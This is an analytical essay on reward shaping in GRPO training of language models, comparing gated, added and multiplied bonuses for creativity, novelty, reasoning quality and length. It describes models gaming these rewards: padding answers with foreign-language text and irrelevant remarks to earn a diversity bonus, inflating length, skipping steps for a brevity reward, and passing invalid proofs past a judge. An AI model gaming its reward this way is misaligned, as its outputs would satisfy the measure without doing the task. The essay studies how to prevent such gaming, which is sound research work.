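Suppose a model writes four responses to a problem, and each receives a creativity bonus between 0 and 1. The plain correct answer gets 0.1, the inventive correct one 0.5, the plain wrong one 0 and the inventive wrong one 1. The bonus has the same weight as correctness. Most designers would give it less, but equal weight makes the effects easy to see. The resulting GRPO advantages are shown below.

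| Reward | Plain, correct | Inventive, correct | Inventive, wrong | Plain, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Bonus added | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.18 | −1.63 |
| Bonus with a gate | 0.68 | 1.28 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Correctness × bonus | −0.24 | 1.70 | −0.73 | −0.73 |
| Bonus added, capped at 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.08 | −0.80 | −1.18 |
| Bonus added, weight decayed to 0.1 | 0.96 | 1.04 | −0.90 | −1.10 |

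Adding the bonus gives the inventive wrong answer a positive advantage, so training reinforces it. All four remedies prevent this, but with the product, the plain correct answer earns only 0.1. This is below the group's average of 0.15, so training discourages it.

The cap and the decay still give wrong answers some of the bonus. When all four answers are wrong, they differ only in their bonuses, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight. A gate, which gives the bonus only to correct answers, fixes this case but not the one where all four answers are correct. Those answers also differ only in their bonuses, so training favours the highest bonus however small the weight.

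### How much accuracy a gated bonus can cost

With an added bonus, the expected reward is p + w·b, where p is the chance of a correct answer, b is the average bonus and w is its weight relative to correctness. With a gate it is p(1 + w·b), if b is now the average bonus among correct answers. A new way of writing increases the expected reward when

p_new / p_old > (1 + w·b_old) / (1 + w·b_new)

An added bonus can therefore offset an accuracy loss of a fixed number of percentage points, while a gated bonus can offset the loss of a fixed share of the model's accuracy. Under Ye and colleagues' weights, w is 0.25. The table shows how far accuracy could fall before raising the creativity score from 0.3 to 0.9 stopped being worthwhile.

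| Accuracy before | Bonus added | Bonus with a gate | Correctness × bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 35% | 43.9% | 16.7% |
| 90% | 75% | 79.0% | 30.0% |

The gate makes the most difference on hard problems, where an added bonus can outweigh all the correctness reward the model could lose, and little difference on easy ones. The product is the most dangerous of the three at 50% and 90%, because the whole reward depends on the creativity score, and tripling that score offsets losing two thirds of the accuracy. A designer can avoid this by multiplying by a factor that stays close to 1.

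Restricting the bonus to correct answers also gives little protection if the bonus is large. When Yeo and colleagues gave longer correct answers a reward of up to 10 and wrong answers nothing, responses rapidly became much longer and held-out performance got somewhat worse.

### A gate on a bonus for good reasoning

Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H2R*, tested a gate directly, with a bonus for the quality of the reasoning rather than its creativity. Their 151 maths problems each have three parts, and the last part usually asks for a proof. OpenAI's o3-mini compared each response with a human solution, decided whether it was correct and gave the reasoning a process score p from 1 to 5. The reward was

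0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, p/4)

for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. During training, the model also received solutions to the first two parts as hints. It received none in the test.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 45.65% of the test problems with the hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that let wrong responses receive part of the bonus, and 39.13% with no gate. The test set has 46 problems, so the model solved about two more with the hard gate than with the soft gate, and about three more than with no gate. The hard gate result comes from three training seeds, which ranged from 20 to 22 problems solved.

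A second comparison in the paper weakens the result further. Tu and colleagues kept the gate and varied two settings, the base reward of 0.6 and the process score that earns the full bonus. The eight other combinations scored between 39.37% and 42.75% and averaged 41.6%. Changing those settings lowered accuracy about as much as loosening or removing the gate did. A gated reward with slightly different settings did no better than the soft gate, although the researchers take the low scores of the ungated versions as support for the gate.

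They also report that without a gate, 34.2% of wrong responses received a high process score, meaning 3 or more. The judge's instructions limited wrong responses to 3, so all of these presumably scored exactly 3, the middle of the scale. With the hard gate, the figure is 0.0%, which probably counts wrong responses that earned a reward for a high score. If no wrong response had scored above 2, the average process score could not have exceeded 3.37 at that accuracy, and the reported average is 3.89.

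There is still good reason to expect the gate to matter in this experiment. GRPO compared only two responses at a time, so the better one got an advantage of 1 and the other −1, however far apart their rewards were. If the ungated reward used the same weights, a wrong response could earn at most 0.3 and a correct one at least 0.7, so a correct response always beat a wrong one with or without the gate. The gate could change the update only when both responses were wrong. In that case, without the gate, the judge's opinion of two failed proofs influenced training as strongly as a correct answer would have.

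The experiment provides little evidence about whether the bonus itself helped, because the paper has no run with the hints but without the process score. In one control, the researchers kept the reward but replaced the hints with ones from other problems, and the three models scored within about one problem of the standard GRPO baseline. If that baseline was rewarded only for correctness, most of the improvement came from the hints.

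### Gates and products for novelty

Hu and colleagues combined three remedies in DIVER: they capped the diversity bonus, reduced its weight during training and gave it only to correct responses. They also tested giving it to all responses or only to wrong ones. In both cases, test accuracy dropped severely and responses grew very long. Adding a length penalty stopped most of the growth, but accuracy stayed poor, so the extra length did not fully explain the drop.

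The damage is surprisingly large, given that DIVER's bonus can offset a loss of at most 6.5 percentage points of accuracy. A likely explanation is that in groups with no correct answers, the bonus alone determines the advantages, so the most unusual wrong answer gets the strongest reinforcement.

DIVER did better than training on correctness alone when its bonus was restricted to correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, average accuracy over six maths benchmarks was 40.7% with correctness alone, 42.3% with the bonus for different wording, 43.0% with the bonus for different formulas and 43.1% with both. On three benchmarks outside maths, the average was 55.2% with correctness alone and between 56.5% and 58.8% with the three versions of DIVER. The maths gain on four other models was 1.5 to 1.7 points. None of these gains is large, but their consistency across models is reasonable evidence that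 a small novelty bonus can help when only correct answers receive it.

#### Multiplying by novelty

Darling multiplies each response's reward by the share of other responses that differ from it in meaning. Li and colleagues compared this with adding the two terms, but only on general chat tasks, where a reward model scores quality and no verifier is available. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first two columns give win rates in per cent, adjusted for length and style respectively. The last column gives the number of distinct answers on a test of variety.

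| Training reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2 | 69.2 | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

Multiplying the two scores and adding them both clearly beat the quality-only run. The differences between the two versions are small, so the comparison doesn't show that multiplying protects correctness better than adding. The designers chose multiplication mainly because it needs no weight to tune and no adjustment for the different scales of the two scores.

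The product also helped in maths. For a 4-billion-parameter model, average pass@1 on four competition benchmarks was 3.5 points higher than with GRPO, and pass@128 was 7.6 points higher. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.9 and 10.2 points. Each problem had 256 sampled responses, so chance in the sampling had little effect, but three of the four benchmarks are small. The smaller model's pass@1 gain ranged from 0.6 points on AIME 2025 to 7.1 on the Brumo competition.

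A variant of the same experiment shows that limiting the bonus to correct answers doesn't fix a bad measure. Li and colleagues multiplied correctness by the share of unusual four-word sequences, so a wrong answer earned nothing. Average pass@1 still fell from 23.4% with GRPO to 22.5%, with drops on three of the four benchmarks. The model had learned to add foreign-language text and irrelevant remarks, which can earn a correct answer the bonus as easily as a new method can. This is the weaker form of a Goodhart distortion, because the trained model still did better than the untrained one, which scored 14.3%.

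Multiplying correctness by diversity, as Darling does, also makes the composite reward hard to interpret. Suppose a model knows one correct method and the classifier treats every wrong response as different from it. If four of eight responses are correct, each correct one differs from four of the other seven and earns 4/7, so the group averages 0.29. If seven are correct, each earns only 1/7 and the average is 0.125. The logged reward falls by more than half while accuracy rises from 50% to 87.5%.

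#### Multiplying the advantage

*Rewarding the Rare* multiplies the advantage, rather than the reward, by a weight that is smaller for more common strategies. Suppose the two plain responses in the group of four above share a strategy and each inventive one has its own. At full strength, the weights are 1/2 for the plain responses and 1 for the inventive ones, so the advantages become 0.5, 1, −1 and −0.5.

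This order of operations has two benefits. The weight is always positive, so it can't give a correct answer a negative advantage or a wrong answer a positive one. And when all the answers are correct, or all wrong, every advantage is 0 before the weighting and stays 0 after it, so the novelty measure can't determine the advantages in that group, as it can with the other methods. The drawback is that the inventive wrong answer gets twice the penalty of the plain wrong one.

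Hu and colleagues, a different team from DIVER's, mainly report the average height of the pass@k curve up to a maximum k. For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems, the average up to k = 64 was 0.131 before training, 0.116 after ordinary GRPO and 0.160 with the rarity weight. The rarity weight's gains over GRPO were smaller in physics, from 0.228 to 0.236, and in medicine, from 0.560 to 0.564. On the hardest maths questions, taken from Humanity's Last Exam, the average up to k = 256 was 0.291 both before training and with the rarity weight, and 0.273 with GRPO.

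These averages are good evidence for users who can sample many answers, but they contain almost no information about accuracy on a single answer, because pass@1 has a weight of only 1/126 in the average up to k = 64. The team reports no loss in pass@1, based on plotted curves.

### Caps and decay

In CDE, Dai and colleagues capped their bonus for surprising text at a third of the size of the correctness reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, then with the bonus at full weight, correct answers score between 1 and 1.33 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.67, so every correct answer still outscores every wrong one. Because right and wrong answers differ by 2, earning the full bonus raises the average reward as much as improving accuracy by about 17 percentage points.

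They then tested whether the bonus also needed to decay. The table shows Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy on four maths benchmarks and its average pass@16 on the three for which they report it.

| Weight of the bonus | Average pass@1 | Average pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus (GRPO) | 48.2% | 57.4% |
| Constant | 48.2% | 53.3% |
| Falls in a straight line | 48.7% | 57.6% |
| Falls along a cosine curve | 49.7% | 58.5% |
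| High, then drops sharply | 50.6% | 59.3% |

A capped bonus with a constant weight was meant to encourage variety, but it did not improve accuracy and lowered pass@16 by about four points. The best schedule kept the weight high at first and then removed the bonus, so training ended with a reward for correctness alone. The researchers' explanation is that the model needs to explore early and settle down later. The ranking of the schedules fits this explanation, but neighbouring schedules differ by about a point, and the paper does not report variation between repeated runs. Its two results tables also give slightly different pass@16 figures for the same methods.

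Their other bonus, based on disagreement between several value predictions, had a constant weight but still shrank steadily during training, because the predictions disagreed less as the model revisited similar text. With 16 predictions, it raised PPO's average accuracy from 46.5% to 48.6%. A length bonus does not shrink this way, because a long response receives the same bonus at the end of training as at the beginning.

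### Reversing the sign of the length term

A length bonus can be given for every answer or only for correct ones. Most studies that compare the two use a bonus for short answers, because developers usually want to save tokens. These studies can still test whether giving the bonus regardless of correctness causes the distortion. Bonuses for long answers drove responses up to the token limit when given this way, so a bonus for short answers should make models stop reasoning too early.

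*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* found that adding a brevity term rapidly shortened responses and lowered the task reward at each of several weights. Ordinary training often lengthens responses, so it could not have caused the shortening. Together with the earlier failures, this result is good evidence that the added term determines the direction of the distortion. An overlong response may never reach an answer, while an overly short one skips steps it needed.

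#### A product that rewards brevity

The team's own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the task reward by

S = 1 / (1 + α × L / L_mean)

where L is the response's length, L_mean is the average length in its group and α sets the strength. Two propositions compare this with adding a length score S to the task reward R with a weight λ. In the additive case, before the division by the standard deviation, the advantage is

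(R − mean R) + λ(S − mean S)

The length part has the same weight λ for right and wrong answers. With the product, the advantage before the division is

R(S − mean S) + mean S × (R − mean R) − cov(R, S)

where cov is the covariance, a number that is the same for the whole group. R now multiplies the length part. For a wrong answer R is 0, so the length part disappears, and all the wrong answers in a group get the same advantage however long they are. With rewards of 0 and 1, the product is equivalent to a gate that subtracts a penalty only from correct answers.

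The table compares GR³ with ordinary GRPO, the outcome-only run, on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It shows accuracy in per cent, with average token counts in brackets.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8 (6,385) | 90.3 (7,256) | 93.0 (3,090) |
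| MATH-500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |

GR³ was more accurate than GRPO on all four benchmarks and used 28% to 65% fewer tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model improved on three of the four and lost 0.3 points on the other. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the 7-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower with GR³, at 41.6% against 42.4%.

The researchers suggest that a shorter response concentrates the reward on the steps that matter. Rewarding brevity may also have raised accuracy by helping more responses finish within the token limits. Training responses were cut off at 16,384 tokens, and the models averaged well over 10,000 on AIME problems, so many long attempts probably never finished. The researchers don't report the completion rate.

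#### How strong the term can be

The team varied α on the smaller model. The results are again accuracy in per cent, with token counts in brackets.

| α | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No length term (GRPO) | 39.6 (13,054) | 85.6 (7,138) |
| 0.10 | 43.2 (10,759) | 88.2 (3,419) |
| 0.20 | 45.1 (10,174) | 88.9 (2,838) |
| 0.33 | 45.2 (8,381) | 89.3 (2,214) |
| 0.50 | 40.5 (7,923) | 87.1 (1,705) |
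| 1.00 | 34.9 (6,316) | 83.0 (848) |

With α = 1, the model did worse than the outcome-only run on both benchmarks, and on MATH-500 it scored 0.9 points lower than before training. Wrong answers received no reward in any of these runs, so a term that applies only to correct answers can still lower accuracy if it is too strong.

The formula for S shows why. At α = 1, a correct response of average length receives 0.50 and one half as long receives 0.67, so a model could halve the length of its responses and lose a quarter of its accuracy without lowering its average reward. At α = 0.33, it could lose only about an eighth. The pressure to shorten responses also persists however short they become, because S depends on a response's length relative to the others in its group. Even after every response has halved in length, the shortest correct ones still receive the highest reward.

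Li and colleagues chose the largest α for which a correct response of average length avoided a negative advantage in at least 99.9% of cases at the start of training. Longer correct responses can still get a negative advantage. Suppose a group has six correct responses of 1,000 tokens, one correct response of 4,000, and one wrong response of 2,000. With α = 0.33, the long correct response earns 0.53 while the group averages 0.68, so its advantage is −0.54. The team proved that when nearly all responses are correct and their lengths differ, some correct ones must earn less than the group average, however small α is.

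Paying a length bonus only for correct answers prevents wrong answers from earning it. Among correct answers, the bonus would still favor longer ones and discourage the shortest.

### Gated rewards for brevity that failed

Li and colleagues also compared GR³ with two earlier kinds of gated length control. One, by Arora and Zanette, reduces the reward for a correct answer by a penalty that grows with the answer's length relative to the group. The other gives no reward to a correct answer that exceeds a fixed length. The table shows results after 800 training steps, in per cent, with token counts in brackets.

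| Reward | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 41.0 (12,885) | 87.2 (5,788) |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.01 | 41.4 (9,544) | 76.0 (1,349) |
| Relative penalty, weight 0.2 | 41.3 (10,412) | 60.5 (1,265) |
| Fixed limit, 4,000 tokens | 32.5 (3,419) | 86.5 (1,438) |
| Fixed limit, 8,000 tokens | 34.8 (6,684) | 87.6 (2,918) |
| GR³ | 44.0 (8,760) | 88.7 (2,405) |

The fixed limits lowered accuracy on AIME, the harder benchmark, where long reasoning is more often necessary. The relative penalty left AIME accuracy unchanged but sharply lowered accuracy on MATH-500, where the model learned to skip steps. When asked to rotate the complex number 7 + 2i by 90° anticlockwise, it wrote a single line and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

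The researchers trace this to the penalty's formula, which divides each response's difference from the average length by the standard deviation of the group's lengths. On an easy problem, the responses may all be nearly the same length. If the standard deviation is one token, a response one token above the average gets the same penalty as a response 1,000 tokens above it in a group where the standard deviation is 1,000. GR³ instead divides by the average length, which doesn't shrink towards zero as the lengths become more similar.

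GRPO's normalisation probably made the accuracy loss worse. With a weight of 0.01, a correct answer always gets a reward between 0.99 and 1, so shorter answers couldn't make up for losing more than about 1% of the model's accuracy. Yet the model scored 76.0% on MATH-500, about 9% less than the 83.9% it scored before training. That loss is too large for the expected reward to explain, but it can come from groups in which every answer is correct. In those groups, the length penalty alone determines the advantages, and normalisation makes a weight of 0.01 as strong as one of 0.2. GR³ discards such groups, which may partly explain its better result.

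Li and colleagues also tried the length term from Kimi k1.5, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but training collapsed and they left out the results. This term is only partly gated. A correct answer scores between 0.5 for the shortest response in the group and −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer never scores above 0, and is penalized by up to 0.5 if it is in the longer half of the group's range. If a group has four wrong answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, their length scores are 0, 0, −0.17 and −0.5, and their advantages are 0.82, 0.82, 0 and −1.63. The model therefore learns to stop sooner on problems it is failing. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to the missing gate, which is plausible, but they show no measurements of how the collapse developed.

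#### Rewards that are neither right nor wrong

Giving a bonus only for correct answers requires a clear line between correct and incorrect, which many tasks lack. In chat training, a reward model gives each response a graded score. Li and colleagues tried applying the length penalty only above a threshold score, at several thresholds, and every version did worse than ordinary GRPO and made responses shorter than the starting model's. With such a threshold, a small improvement in quality can lower the reward by moving a response into the range where the penalty applies.

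The product has no such jump. Qwen3-8B trained with it scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard with 1,178 tokens per response, compared with 90.6 and 2,343 tokens for GRPO. Here α was only 0.00133, so halving a response of average length would raise its reward by less than 0.1%, yet responses were about half as long as with GRPO. A tiny length term can have a large effect when the scores in a group are close together.

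### When every answer is wrong

The strongest objection to a gate is that it removes the bonus on problems where every attempt fails, which is where designers most wanted it. Every attempt earns 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Multiplying the reward or the advantage has the same effect.

Dai and colleagues provide the best argument for letting wrong answers keep a small bonus. During ordinary GRPO training, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones, so its confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was right. With the capped bonus, confident mistakes earned less than hesitant ones, and the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers lasted throughout training. That difference would help a user choose between several sampled answers. Limiting the bonus to correct answers would remove the part that penalises confident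 mistakes.

Hints also provide a training signal on hard problems, without rewarding failure. They make the model more likely to reach a correct answer, which the correctness reward can then reinforce. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 30.4% of the test problems after training without hints, 39.1% after training with o3-mini's solutions to the earlier parts of a problem, and 45.7% with human solutions. For the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, o3-mini's hints added 15.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 26.1). But hints require problems that come in parts, or someone to write the intermediate steps.

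### When the verifier is wrong

Restricting the bonus to correct answers is only as reliable as the verifier that checks them. An answer-matching rule gives the full bonus to a lucky guess with long or unusual reasoning. The risk is greater with proofs because the problem already states the conclusion. Tu and colleagues point out that a model can write invalid steps and then copy the statement it has to prove. Their judge assesses both whether the proof is correct and how good the reasoning is, so a response that the judge wrongly accepts can qualify for the bonus and also receive a larger one.

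Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen responses, and the judge, o3-mini, agreed with them on 19, with a confidence interval from 76% to 99%. Two other judge models were somewhat stricter. Of the same 46 responses from the model trained with o3-mini's hints, o3-mini accepted 16, GPT-4o 14 and DeepSeek-R1 13. If DeepSeek-R1 is right, about one in five of the responses that o3-mini accepted should have earned nothing.
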